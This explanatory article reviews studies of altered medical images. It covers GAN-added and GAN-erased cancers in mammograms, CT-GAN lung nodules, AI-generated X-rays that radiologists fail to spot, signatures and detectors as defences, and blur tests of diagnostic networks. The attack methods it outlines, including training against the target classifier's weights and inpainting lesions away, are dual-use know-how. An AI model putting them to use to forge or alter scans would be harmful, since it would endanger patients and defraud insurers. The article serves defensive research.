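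The combined figure mostly reflects added cancers, which account for 319 of the 363 images. Removing a cancer from an image is probably more harmful than adding one, since it could delay treatment. Removal worked almost every time, but it was tested on only 44 images.

The classifier's AUC was 0.82 on the original images and 0.94 on the altered ones. For the altered images, the group switched the labels, so an image with an added cancer counted as positive and one with an erased cancer counted as negative. The 0.94 therefore shows that the alterations misled the classifier, which gave an image with an added cancer a higher score than one with an erased cancer 94% of the time. Under the original labels, the same scores would give an AUC of 0.06. Finlayson and colleagues kept the original labels, which is why their successful attacks gave AUCs near zero.

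Oddly, the classifier separated false cancers from false normals better than it separated real cancers from real normals. This is probably because the discriminator started with the trained weights of the classifier under attack, so the generator was trained against a network that initially responded to the same features as the classifier.

The attacker in this threat model has both the software's weights and the hospital's own training images. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a GAN on outside images instead, but they did not try it. Invisible perturbations become much less effective when the attacker's model and data differ from the target's. Alterations to the tumour itself might remain more effective, since any competent reader should respond to them, but the Pittsburgh experiment cannot show whether they do.

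### Five radiologists look for fakes

In the same study, five breast radiologists were asked to pick out the altered images. Four were attending radiologists with 7 to 14 years of experience in breast imaging, and the fifth was a fellow with less than one. They marked each image as real, not real, or unsure.

The radiologists completed five sessions. In the first, they viewed 100 images that they knew were real, to get used to the reduced size. In the second, they judged another 100 real images without being told that all were real. In the third, they judged 436 images, about half of them altered. The fourth was training, in which they studied 100 originals, each beside its altered version and a picture of the difference between the two. In the fifth, they judged 440 new images, again about half altered.

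The table compares the third session with the fifth. False alarms are real images that the radiologist did not call real, including a few marked "unsure".

| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes caught before training | False alarms before | Fakes caught after training | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
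| 4 (7) | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

The share of fakes caught means little without the false alarm rate, since a radiologist who called every image fake would catch them all. Someone guessing would flag real and altered images equally often, so the gap between the two rates is a better measure of skill. Before training, Reader 4's gap was 65 points. Reader 5 caught more fakes than Reader 1 or Reader 3, but her gap was only 5 points, close to guessing. Reader 3 missed most of the fakes but flagged almost no real images, so any image she flagged would have been worth taking seriously as a possible fake.

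Neither experience nor time spent on the images explains which readers did well. Reader 4 had half Reader 1's experience and did much better. Readers 2 and 5 spent far longer than the others and had the lowest overall accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the more experienced readers recognise fakes with little or no downside. The results look less favourable when measured by the gap between the shares of altered and real images that each reader doubted. Reader 3's gap grew from 35 points to 48, and Reader 4's stayed at 65. Reader 2 caught more fakes but also doubted more real images, and her gap fell from 16 points to 14. Reader 1's fell from 23 to 15. After training, Reader 5 doubted real images more often than altered ones. The average gap went from 29 points to 27, so the training did not help the group as a whole. Nobody explained the images to the readers during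 the training session, and a proper course might work better.

The erased cancers could do the most harm. Before training, the readers caught between 24% and 68% of them. After training, they caught between 22% and 84%, and Reader 4 caught the most.

These figures come from sessions in which half the images were fakes. When all 100 images were real and the readers didn't know it, they failed to recognise 8% to 47% of them as real. Reader 4 doubted 40% of the real images in that session, but only 6% once there were fakes to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues argue that clinics could tolerate some false alarms, but if one image in 10,000 had been altered, a radiologist with Reader 4's results in the third session would raise about 600 false alarms for each altered image and have a 29% chance of missing it.

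Two of the readers also judged smaller versions of the images, 1,024 by 832 pixels. Reader 1 caught 61% of those fakes, twice her rate on the larger images, and raised false alarms about as often. In Zurich, by contrast, larger images had made tampering easier to spot. How well the generator works at a given size seems to matter more than the size itself, although two readers are too few to be sure.

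### A wrong diagnosis or a false image

According to the study's abstract, the altered images changed 69.1% of the classifier's correct diagnoses, and the radiologists identified 29% to 71% of the altered images. These figures are not directly comparable because the classifier and the radiologists did different tasks. The classifier had to decide whether each image showed cancer and could not label it fake, while the radiologists were asked only whether each image was real. A radiologist who called an altered image real might still have spotted traces of the original tumour in it.

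A press release from UPMC (2021), the hospital system where the group had collected the images, added to the confusion by giving 29% to 71% as the experts' accuracy in judging whether images were authentic. That range covers only the altered images. On real and altered images together, accuracy before training ranged from 53% to 82%.

Calling the classifier "fooled" can be misleading, because an attack can succeed without any error by the model. If a generator erases a tumour without leaving a trace, a negative reading is correct for the image even though the patient has cancer. A perfect reader, human or machine, would give that reading every time, so the best classifier would have the highest "fooled" rate on perfectly altered images.

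With an invisible perturbation, by contrast, the evidence is intact and the wrong answer is the model's own error.

The Pittsburgh images could all belong to one case or the other, or be a mix of both. The group designed the generators to change cancerous tissue, and the published examples show visible changes. But the discriminator began as a copy of the classifier, so some alterations may have worked by exploiting the classifier's peculiarities instead of by producing a convincing tumour, and the experiment cannot show how many did.

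A further reading session could show whether the classifier's errors on altered mammograms come from the images or from the classifier. Radiologists who know nothing about the tampering would diagnose both the originals and the altered versions. If they found the cancer in an original but, like the classifier, missed it in the altered version, the error would come from the image. If they still found the cancer where the classifier no longer did, the error would come from the classifier. The Zurich group asked for recall ratings on altered images but had no classifier to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues list the effect on radiologists' diagnoses as future work.

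Shandong Wu, the senior researcher in Pittsburgh, told UPMC that his group was exploring adversarial training, which he described as teaching the model that such images are manipulated. This might help software recognise an altered image, but it cannot recover a tumour that has been removed from the file. The hospital needs the original image, or a way to tell that someone has replaced it.

Even a digital fingerprint of the file would help only if the imaging device computed it before the tampering. Becker and colleagues imagined malicious software hidden in the devices that would usually lie dormant but occasionally alter a scan. A fingerprint computed after the alteration would match the false image, so it wouldn't reveal the tampering.

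A radiologist in a clinic has some protection that the readers in Pittsburgh lacked. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier scans, clinical notes and the patient's history can reveal that someone has replaced the whole mammogram. They consider a local change to the patient's own image harder to catch. Still, a careless forger might expose the change by erasing a mass from only one of the two views of a breast.

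### Newer generators and newer reader tests

Most researchers who add or remove lesions have a harmless purpose, such as giving a network more examples to learn from, since cancers are rare in screening data. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* describes a method from 2020 that, like the Zurich network, adds lesions to normal tissue and removes them from abnormal tissue. Anyone who wanted to tamper with mammograms could use the same tools.

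Several groups have tested whether radiologists can recognise generated or edited mammograms, usually with small images. Zakka and colleagues showed four breast radiologists 100 mammograms at 512 by 512 pixels, about half of them generated by a GAN. The average AUC for telling real from generated images was 0.54, barely above chance, but individual scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.74. The group had edited some of the generated images to change features such as breast density or implants, but had not added cancers.

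Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*, used CycleGANs to make fatty breasts look dense. Two radiologists and a surgical oncologist tried to identify the altered images among 180 mammograms, half of them altered. Their average AUC ranged from 0.62 for the most convincing combination of model and view to 0.95 for the least. The signs of alteration they reported included distorted nipples, small dark holes, and clumps of glandular tissue beside the chest muscle. The researchers had shrunk the images to hide the checkerboard pattern, so the test measured whether the anatomy looked plausible. A radiologist with the full-size image might have done better.

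Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. In training, a program adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, ε is the noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the last image is almost pure noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Training is more stable because there is no discriminator to keep in balance with the generator.

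In *MAM-E*, Montoya-del-Angel, Sam-Millan and colleagues (2024) generated mammograms this way from short written descriptions. A radiologist with 30 years of experience scored an AUC of 0.49 at telling them from real ones. The group also released a simple graphical interface that lets users mark where on the breast the system should draw a mass, but no radiologist assessed those masses.

Inpainting changes only a marked area of an image. A diffusion program can do this by restoring the surrounding tissue at every step, with the right amount of noise added. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) used this method to erase lesions from 1,410 mammograms. They trained the network only on normal mammograms, so it filled each marked box with normal-looking tissue.

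They aimed to improve classifiers by adding the erased images to the training data as normal examples. Across four classifiers, sensitivity at 80% specificity rose by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of the erased images and 30 real normal ones without knowing which were which. In both groups, the tissue inside the boxes mostly scored 3 or 4 out of 5 for looking healthy, with the real tissue scoring somewhat higher. This comes closer than the Pittsburgh sessions to testing whether the area looks like healthy tissue after a tumour is erased. But the radiologist also gave many of the real mammograms only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, and complained of low contrast and cropped tissue in the dataset. These flaws make the erased images look better by comparison. In a separate review by six radiologists, larger erased areas tended to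 look less convincing. An attacker using this method would have to know where the tumour was.

Altering a mammogram is harder when both views of the breast must be changed consistently, though this may not be true for long. In *MammoFlow*, Du, Barrientos and colleagues (2026) generated both views together using flow matching, a method related to diffusion, with a penalty for tissue that did not match between the views. Two radiologists judged 20 pairs from each of three generators and 20 real pairs. They thought the two views belonged together in 97.5% of the MammoFlow pairs, but called only 37.5% of those pairs real, compared with 97.5% of the genuine ones. They were much better at detecting generated images than the radiologists to whom Zakka and colleagues and Montoya-del-Angel and colleagues showed single images. Seeing a second view may have helped, or images from the two weaker generators,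 which they almost never accepted as real, may have made them suspicious.

Software may become better than radiologists at detecting fake scans. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared a detector with a radiologist on real and fully synthetic ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images. The detector was right 89.8% of the time and the radiologist 72.3%. The comparison included no mammograms, and the detector had been trained on images from the same generators that made the synthetic test images. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a detector for the more relevant case of real scans in which an image editor has added or removed a lesion. They trained it with the location of each edit so that it could point to the suspicious area as well as flag the scan.

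## Altered CT scans and AI-generated X-rays

The Pittsburgh study did not test whether radiologists would miss the erased cancers in ordinary reading. Two years earlier, a group led from Ben-Gurion University in Israel had tested how radiologists diagnosed altered CT scans of the lungs. A CT scanner combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a stack of cross-sections, so a forged tumour has to look right in every cross-section it passes through.

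### Nodules added and removed

Lung nodules are small round masses. Most under 8 mm are harmless, but larger ones may be cancer. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one GAN to add large nodules to scans and another to remove them. Their program cuts a small block out of the scan, blanks the central eighth of it, and fills the gap with tissue that fits the surroundings. It leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. The group had also tried CycleGAN, the method from the Zurich experiment, but it did not produce realistic tumours in three dimensions.

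Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete scans without knowing that the group had altered 60 of them. The group also ran the scans through software that had won a million-dollar competition in lung cancer diagnosis in 2017. The table shows how many readings found cancer.

| Scans | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 without cancer, untouched | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
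| 30 without cancer, nodules added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 10 with cancer, untouched | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 30 with cancer, nodules removed | 9 of 90 | 4 of 30 |

The radiologists made one error in 60 readings of untouched scans. On the altered scans, both they and the software nearly always gave the diagnosis a forger would have wanted. For removed nodules, the text of the paper reports success rates of 94% against the radiologists and 100% against the software, but these counts give 90% and 87%. The term "cancer" is also imprecise here, because the labels came from radiologists who had marked large nodules on the original scans, not from biopsies.

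Unlike the Pittsburgh group, Mirsky and colleagues trained their GANs without using the software they attacked. People and the software then made the same mistakes, most likely because the images themselves were convincing. If so, a radiologist working alongside the software would have given the patient very little protection.

When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had looked abnormal, one radiologist mentioned noise where a nodule had been removed, and the others had noticed nothing. The radiologists thought that about a third of the added nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them called for follow-up. A biopsy would probably show that an added nodule was fake, but only after the patient had been badly frightened. If a nodule had been removed from the scan, only an earlier scan that showed it would prompt a second look.

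The group then told the three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 different scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed nodules. Each percentage is based on only 15 readings, because each radiologist read five scans with added nodules and five with removed ones.

The warning helped much more with added nodules than with erased ones, probably because a radiologist who suspects tampering can examine a nodule closely, while an erased nodule leaves no obvious place to look. The radiologists recognised the erasure in 2 of 30 judgements of spots where the program had erased a nodule, and suspected one in 5 of 23 judgements of untouched spots. In this small sample, they did no better than guessing.

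Radiologists can catch cruder alterations. Mirsky and colleagues had a program paste real tumours from other patients into ten healthy scans, and one of the three radiologists, who knew to look for fakes, identified all ten. The pasted tumours had mismatched noise and cut across airways. But the same radiologist called three of ten genuine scans fake.

### X-rays made on request

CT-GAN required programming skill and a collection of annotated scans. By 2025, a person with neither could ask a chatbot for an X-ray.

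In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested how convincing AI-generated X-rays are. They recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, with up to 40 years of experience, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Half of the 264 X-rays were real and half were synthetic.

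The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, describes two sets of images. The first had 154 X-rays of various body parts, 77 of them generated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that people could use through ChatGPT. The second had 110 chest X-rays, 55 of them generated by RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built to produce chest X-rays. Fakes of this kind would be more useful for inventing a fracture for an insurance claim than for secretly altering a hospital record, because a patient's earlier X-rays would show different bones.

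The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the 154 mixed images and gave diagnoses without knowing the purpose of the study. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that their diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and fake images. A fake X-ray has no patient, so an accurate diagnosis presumably means one that matched the finding the researchers had asked GPT-4o to draw.

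The researchers then asked whether the readers had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images looked AI-generated. AI or Not, a company promoting its own detection software, misreports this figure as the share of fake X-rays that radiologists identified, and JUCM misreports it as the share of radiologists who thought the fakes technically poor. The abstract is clear that the 41% is a share of readers, not images. With so few readers, the share among radiologists in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

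Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they sorted real from fake with 75% accuracy on the GPT-4o set and 70% on the chest set, where guessing would give 50%. These are percentages of images, so they don't show that the warning raised detection from 41% to 75%. Individual readers ranged from 58% to 92% on the GPT-4o set. For the chest set, RSNA's release gives a range of 62% to 78%, but the abstract gives those numbers as a confidence interval for the average. RSNA may have mistaken the interval for the range, in which case the real spread between readers was probably wider.

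Years of experience made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence because, with 17 readers, only a correlation of about 0.48 or more would have been statistically significant. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a larger experiment at the University of Edinburgh, in which 182 radiologists judged 20 synthetic and 10 real images of several kinds. They recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images, and experience again had no detectable effect. Familiarity with the type of image may help a little. In Tordjman's study, musculoskeletal radiologists did better than their colleagues, and in Edinburgh, specialists in the relevant field were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the rest.

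Tordjman and colleagues gave the same task to four multimodal models, general-purpose AI systems that accept images as well as text. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) lists their accuracy on the GPT-4o set: 85.1% for GPT-4o, 82.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 59.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two were barely better than guessing. On the chest set, the four models' accuracy ranged from 52% to 89%, and GPT-4o fell to 75.5%. So how well a model recognised fakes depended heavily on which generator had made them. The researchers ran these tests in 2025, and later models could score quite differently.

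The radiologists in Tordjman's study most often recognized the fakes by their smooth, even bones, uniform grain and slightly unnatural soft tissue, and the researchers concede that later image generators may not have these flaws. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 320 real chest X-rays showing disease and 1,280 synthetic ones. Half of the synthetic images were generated from a written description alone. For the other half, the model also received a normal X-ray from a person of similar age and the same sex, with instructions to add the disease.

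The radiologists caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. They mistook only 7.6% of the real images for fakes. Averaging their success on real and fake images gives 68.7%, almost the same as the 70% in Tordjman's chest set, but the average doesn't show how many fakes they missed. When the researchers later showed each radiologist a missed fake beside a real X-ray with the same disease, the radiologists picked out the fake about four times in five.

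### What a warning changes

Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the radiologists in their study missed signs of tampering because of inattentional blindness, the tendency to overlook something visible while concentrating on another task, in this case looking for disease. Warning radiologists about forgery directs their attention to it and also leads them to expect that fakes are common enough to suspect. That expectation was correct in all of these experiments, because at least half the images in each were altered or synthetic.

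Clinics give no such warning about a particular scan. They could issue a standing one, but radiologists who see thousands of genuine images for every fake would probably stop acting on it, and they would have some reason to. The useful quantity here is the positive predictive value, the chance that an image flagged as fake really is fake:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

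Here p is the share of images that are fake, sensitivity is the share of fakes flagged, and specificity is the share of real images not flagged. The table shows what would happen if a detector, human or machine, checked 10,000 images with 75% accuracy on both real and fake ones.

| Fakes among 10,000 images | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | Chance that a flagged image is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
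| 5,000 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% |
| 100 | 75 | 2,475 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.75 | about 2,500 | 0.03% |

If one image in 10,000 were fake, about one in 3,300 of the detector's flags would be correct, and the detector would still miss a quarter of the fakes. The radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues raised fewer false alarms. At their rates, about one flag in 1,700 would be correct, but they would miss more than half of the fakes. The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it may be far lower.

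At that rate, a detector that catches 75% of fakes would have to flag no more than about one in 13,000 real images for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming such a low false-alarm rate would take a test on about 40,000 real images with no false alarms. Wang and colleagues used 320 real X-rays, Tordjman and colleagues 132, and the Edinburgh group 10.

A detector's flags are more likely to be correct when someone already has a reason to doubt the images. If an insurer checks only disputed claims, and one in ten of those contains a fake, the 75% detector's flags are right a quarter of the time. A flag is then poor proof of fraud, but it could justify asking the clinic for the original file.

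### Signatures, watermarks and detectors

In an editorial on Tordjman's study, Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna of the University of Toronto concluded that looking at an image may no longer be enough to establish that it is real (AuntMinnie, *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*). The alternative is to check where the file came from.

A cryptographic signature does this most directly. The scanner computes a short string of digits from each image file it makes, and changing even one pixel would change the string. The scanner then signs the string with a secret key. The radiologist's viewing software recomputes the string and checks the signature with a matching public key. The check detects any change made after signing, so it would expose an invisible adversarial perturbation as readily as a forged tumour. It also avoids the base-rate problem almost entirely, because a correctly handled genuine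 file passes every time.

Signatures are hard to handle correctly in mammography because the manufacturer's software changes the pixels before anyone reads the image. A signature computed on the unprocessed data would not match the processed image, so the system has to sign again after each legitimate change. Like a fingerprint, a signature does not detect tampering inside the scanner before signing or inside the viewing program after the check. It also doesn't help with images that were never signed, such as old scans or a picture of an X-ray that a claimant emails to an insurer.

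DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already supports digital signatures. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some suppliers of image archives offered this feature, but that the researchers had never seen an archive using it. In 2026 Tordjman and colleagues recommended that imaging machines attach signatures automatically when they capture an image, which suggests that this was still not routine. Encrypting scans as they travel between machines is a more basic precaution, but it does not protect stored files. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky's group that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic.

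Signatures also can't restore the original data. Yisroel Mirsky, who led the CT-GAN study, says in JD Supra's *Addressing Deep Fake Scans Is Critical* that a mismatch immediately shows that someone has changed the pixels or the accompanying data. But little can be done after an attacker has altered a whole archive. He recommends regular backups kept offline and off site.

A watermark is a faint signal hidden in an image's pixels. Some kinds break where someone edits the image, so they can show which part changed, which a plain signature can't do. But watermarking slightly alters every image. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical device that used watermarking, and thought the added noise might be the reason. A mark that no radiologist notices could still affect an AI reader. If only some hospitals used watermarks, a network trained on their images could learn the mark as a shortcut. Watermarks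 that an AI company puts into its synthetic images are a separate measure, and a forger can avoid them by using a generator that doesn't add one.

Detection software doesn't depend on the scanner, so it is the only one of these protections that can assess an old or emailed image. But it has to recognise the traces left by the generator, which vary. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that finds edits in photographs from the camera's characteristic noise. It failed on their CT scans because a CT image is reconstructed from many measurements and has a different kind of noise. AI or Not claims that its product caught every synthetic X-ray in Tordjman's public collection, with 95% accuracy overall. If half the images in that test were real, it must have flagged about one real X-ray in ten. If one X-ray in 10,000 were fake, that rate would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms for each fake.

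### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no public record of an attacker altering a patient's scan to change a diagnosis. In 2019, The HIPAA Journal's *Malware Alters CT Scans and Creates and Removes Tumors* described CT-GAN as a demonstration that nobody was using in real attacks. Inside Telecom's *Hacked images can fool algorithms that detect cancer*, written when the Pittsburgh study appeared in 2021, also reported no known real case and said that most attacks on hospitals steal patient data or lock computers for ransom. Both articles are now several years old, but in 2026 both Tordjman and Wang's group still described fraud with fake X-rays as a possibility rather than something they had found.

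The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a good forgery might never be discovered. If someone erased a cancer from a screening mammogram, the cancer would probably be diagnosed months later as an interval cancer. A radiologist reviewing the earlier file would see normal tissue and could reasonably conclude that the tumour had grown since the screen.

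## Blurred mammograms and what readers rely on

Blur is a more ordinary problem than forgery. It removes some detail from a mammogram but adds nothing false. Researchers can also use blur to find out what a reader relies on. If the reader's answers change when a certain kind of detail disappears, the reader was probably using it.

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) at New York University gave radiologists and neural networks the same mammograms at the same levels of blur. They found that blur impaired both the radiologists and the networks on microcalcifications, but only the networks on masses and other soft tissue lesions.

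### What the filter removes

Mathematically, any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Long waves carry the broad patches of light and dark, and short waves carry edges and specks. A low-pass filter keeps the long waves and weakens the short ones. The Gaussian version used in New York multiplies the strength of each wave by

M = exp(−f² / (2f₀²))

Here f is the wave's frequency in cycles per millimetre of breast, and f₀ is the cutoff frequency, which sets the amount of blur. A wave at a tenth of the cutoff keeps 99.5% of its strength, a wave at the cutoff keeps 61%, and a wave at twice the cutoff keeps 14%. The group labelled each blur level by the wavelength at the cutoff, so a longer wavelength means more blur. The eight blurred levels ran from 0.17 mm to 4 mm, and the ninth level was the unblurred image.

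Suppose a calcium speck is about 0.25 mm wide and a mass is about 9 mm wide, and both fade smoothly from the centre outwards. The formula gives the share of each one's peak contrast that remains after blurring.

| Cutoff wavelength | Speck | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 mm | 78% | almost 100% |
| 1 mm | 28% | 99.8% |
| 4 mm | 2% | 98% |

The strongest blur nearly erases the speck but barely changes the centre of the mass. Real masses lose some fine detail, such as their spikes and sharp borders, but a radiologist can still see the dense lump. The thin lines of an architectural distortion are also fine detail, so blur affects them too.

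*Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* had already reported that a mammogram classifier was sensitive to four kinds of image degradation. Makino and colleagues concentrated on blur because it removes one well-defined kind of information. Testing a network at another hospital would be more realistic, but many properties of the images would change at once, making it hard to tell which one mattered. Blur also occurs in practice when the woman or the machine moves during the exposure, and manufacturers' software affects sharpness too.

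### Ten radiologists and two network designs

The test set had 720 screening examinations covering 1,440 breasts. Of these breasts, 62 had cancer, 356 had benign lesions, and 1,022 had never needed a biopsy. The malignant lesions comprised 26 groups of microcalcifications, 21 masses, 12 asymmetries and 4 architectural distortions. The researchers combined the last three types as "soft tissue lesions" because there were too few of each to analyse separately.

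Ten radiologists each read all 720 examinations, at a blur level chosen at random for each examination, and said whether each breast contained a cancer. They saw each examination only once, because remembering the sharp version would change how they read the blurred one.

The networks had no such problem. The group tested two designs, both published in 2019. One zooms in on suspicious areas but processes one image at a time, while the other processes all the views together without zooming in. The group trained five copies of each from different random starting weights and ran every copy on every examination at all nine levels. The two designs led to the same conclusions. All the training and test images came from the university's own collection of 229,426 examinations.

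The radiologists' answers therefore filled only a ninth of the grid that the networks filled completely. A radiologist who happened to see the easy cancers sharp and the hard ones blurred would seem to suffer badly from blur. To separate the effect of blur from this kind of luck, the group fitted a statistical model:

log-odds of answering "cancer" = b + μ + γ + ν

- b is the general tendency to call lesions of that group cancer.
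- μ belongs to the individual case, and is high for a breast that looks obviously malignant.
- γ is the effect of a given blur level on that group of lesions, which is what the researchers wanted to know.
- ν is the reader's own habit with that group, such as a readiness to suspect calcifications.

If b is −0.5, μ is 1.0 and ν is 0.3, the log-odds on a sharp image are 0.8, and the reader answers "cancer" 69% of the time. A blur effect of −1.0 lowers the log-odds to −0.2 and the rate to 45%. Because all ten radiologists read the same cases, the model can use everyone's answers on a case to estimate how suspicious it looks, and one radiologist's answers on all her cases to estimate how she behaves. It can then predict the readings that never took place. The group applied the same procedure to the networks' answers to make the comparison fair.

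The model assumes at the outset that every term is probably close to zero, which pulls the estimated effect of blur towards zero when data are scarce. The radiologists provided only about 30 readings of cancers of each type at each blur level, so the analysis could easily have missed a small effect of blur on their performance.

### What the blur did

Makino and colleagues examined two outcomes, confidence and separation. Confidence, measured by γ, is the tendency to call a lesion cancer, rightly or wrongly. Separation is the distance between the answers for cancers and the answers for other breasts. For yes-or-no answers, it equals the share of cancers called malignant minus the share of other breasts called malignant, so 70% and 20% would give a separation of 0.5.

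| | Microcalcifications | Soft tissue lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | Confidence and separation fell | Almost no change |
| Networks trained on sharp images | Confidence and separation fell | Confidence and separation fell |
| Networks trained on blurred images | Both still fell, slightly less | Confidence fell less, separation held steady |

With microcalcifications, the radiologists' separation fell steadily over the milder blurs and then levelled off, while the networks' separation held at first, then fell and kept falling under the severe blurs. This might mean that radiologists and networks used different details, but Makino and colleagues called the result inconclusive because blur harmed both.

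The contrast was much clearer for soft tissue lesions. It is unlikely to be due only to limited data, because a similar number of readings was enough to show the radiologists' difficulty with microcalcifications.

The radiologists could probably see at least the strongest blurs, so invisibility is also unlikely to explain why they were unaffected. Makino and colleagues cite an experiment in which simulated movement became visible to radiologists at 0.4 mm, and note that only three of their eight blur levels were below that figure. The comparison is loose because the 0.4 mm is a distance moved, while the blur levels are wavelengths. A breast that slides 0.4 mm at a steady speed smears each point about as widely as a filter with a 0.7 mm cutoff would. The strongest blurs were far above both figures.

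A network trained only on sharp mammograms might also fail on blurred ones because they look unfamiliar, even if they contain all the information it needs. To test this, the group trained more networks on images with the same blur as the test images. This helped only slightly for microcalcifications, so the blur had destroyed information that the networks needed. For soft tissue lesions, the networks trained on blurred images distinguished breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well as the original networks did on sharp images. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information to detect these lesions, and the original networks had done worse on them mostly because of distribution shift.

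The retrained networks were also less affected than the radiologists by blurring of microcalcifications, which the group sees as a possible advantage in practice. However, the radiologists had no comparable training on blurred images, and a clinic would normally repeat a badly blurred mammogram.

### How pooling hides the difference

If the group had analysed all lesions together, radiologists and networks would have seemed about equally sensitive to blur. The table shows how this can happen, using invented counts of cancers found.

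| | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, blurred | Networks, sharp | Networks, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cancers with microcalcifications | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 50 soft tissue cancers | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| All 100 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

In the bottom row, the radiologists and the networks both fall from 80 cancers to 60. The radiologists lose 20 cancers of one type and none of the other, while the networks lose 10 of each.

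Makino and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups makes a relationship that holds within them disappear or reverse. Many statisticians reserve the name for cases where the relationship has the same direction in every group and reverses in the combined data. The practical problem is the same under either definition. The combined figure also depends on the mix of lesions. With 20 microcalcification cancers and 80 soft tissue cancers, the same detection rates would mean that blurring reduced the number of cancers detected from 80 to 72 for the radiologists and from 80 to 60 for the networks. A developer who reports only one overall figure for robustness to blur could therefore make a product look more or less like a radiologist by changing the mix of lesions in the test set.

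### Inside and outside the marked areas

The group then tested which parts of the image contained the fine detail that the networks used. Seven radiologists read unblurred versions of 120 of the examinations. In each view of a breast they thought cancerous, they drew as many as three boxes, each about 250 by 250 pixels, around the most suspicious areas. The researchers blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image, and ran the networks trained on sharp mammograms on the results.

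For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes reduced separation about as much as mild blur everywhere, so at that scale the networks were mostly using the areas the radiologists had picked. As the blur became severe, the effect of blurring inside the boxes stopped growing, while the effect of blurring outside them continued to increase. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the outside reduced separation about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring only the inside reduced it less.

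On an image of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, three such boxes would cover about 3% of the area. Blurring the other 97% makes the image look unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity explained most of the networks' trouble with soft tissue lesions in the retraining test. The box test therefore does not show that the networks were looking for cancer in the wrong place. The group did not repeat it with the retrained networks. Blurring boxes of the same size placed at random would also have been a useful control.

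### Spurious details or unseen signs

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) drew bolder conclusions in their preprint than they did in 2022. In the preprint, they called the fine details that networks used in soft tissue lesions spurious, and suggested that those in microcalcifications might be spurious or might be new markers of disease. In 2022 they wrote only that radiologists and networks appear to use different features for soft tissue lesions. A summary published by the Association of American Universities is closer in tone to the preprint. In it, Krzysztof Geras, one of the study's leaders, says the divergence "must be understood and corrected" before anyone trusts such systems with critical decisions.

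Correcting the networks' reliance on fine details makes sense if those details are spurious. The main argument that they are spurious is that networks trained without them did about as well. But a detail can be unnecessary and still be a real sign of cancer. Fever and a cough both point to pneumonia, and a doctor who can check only one of them may still do well. The blur experiment can't show whether the networks learned fine texture that generally accompanies cancer or texture that merely accompanied it in one university's images, like the shortcuts that make a model dependent on a particular hospital's data.

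The preprint also included an explanation that the published paper dropped. It proposed that networks rely on the borders of masses and radiologists on their bright interiors, in which case networks would perform worse on dense breasts, where tissue often hides the borders. This fits poorly with the group's own box test. A 250-pixel box is roughly 2 cm across on most machines, enough to contain the border of a typical screen-detected cancer. If networks relied mainly on borders, blurring inside the boxes should have impaired their performance the most.

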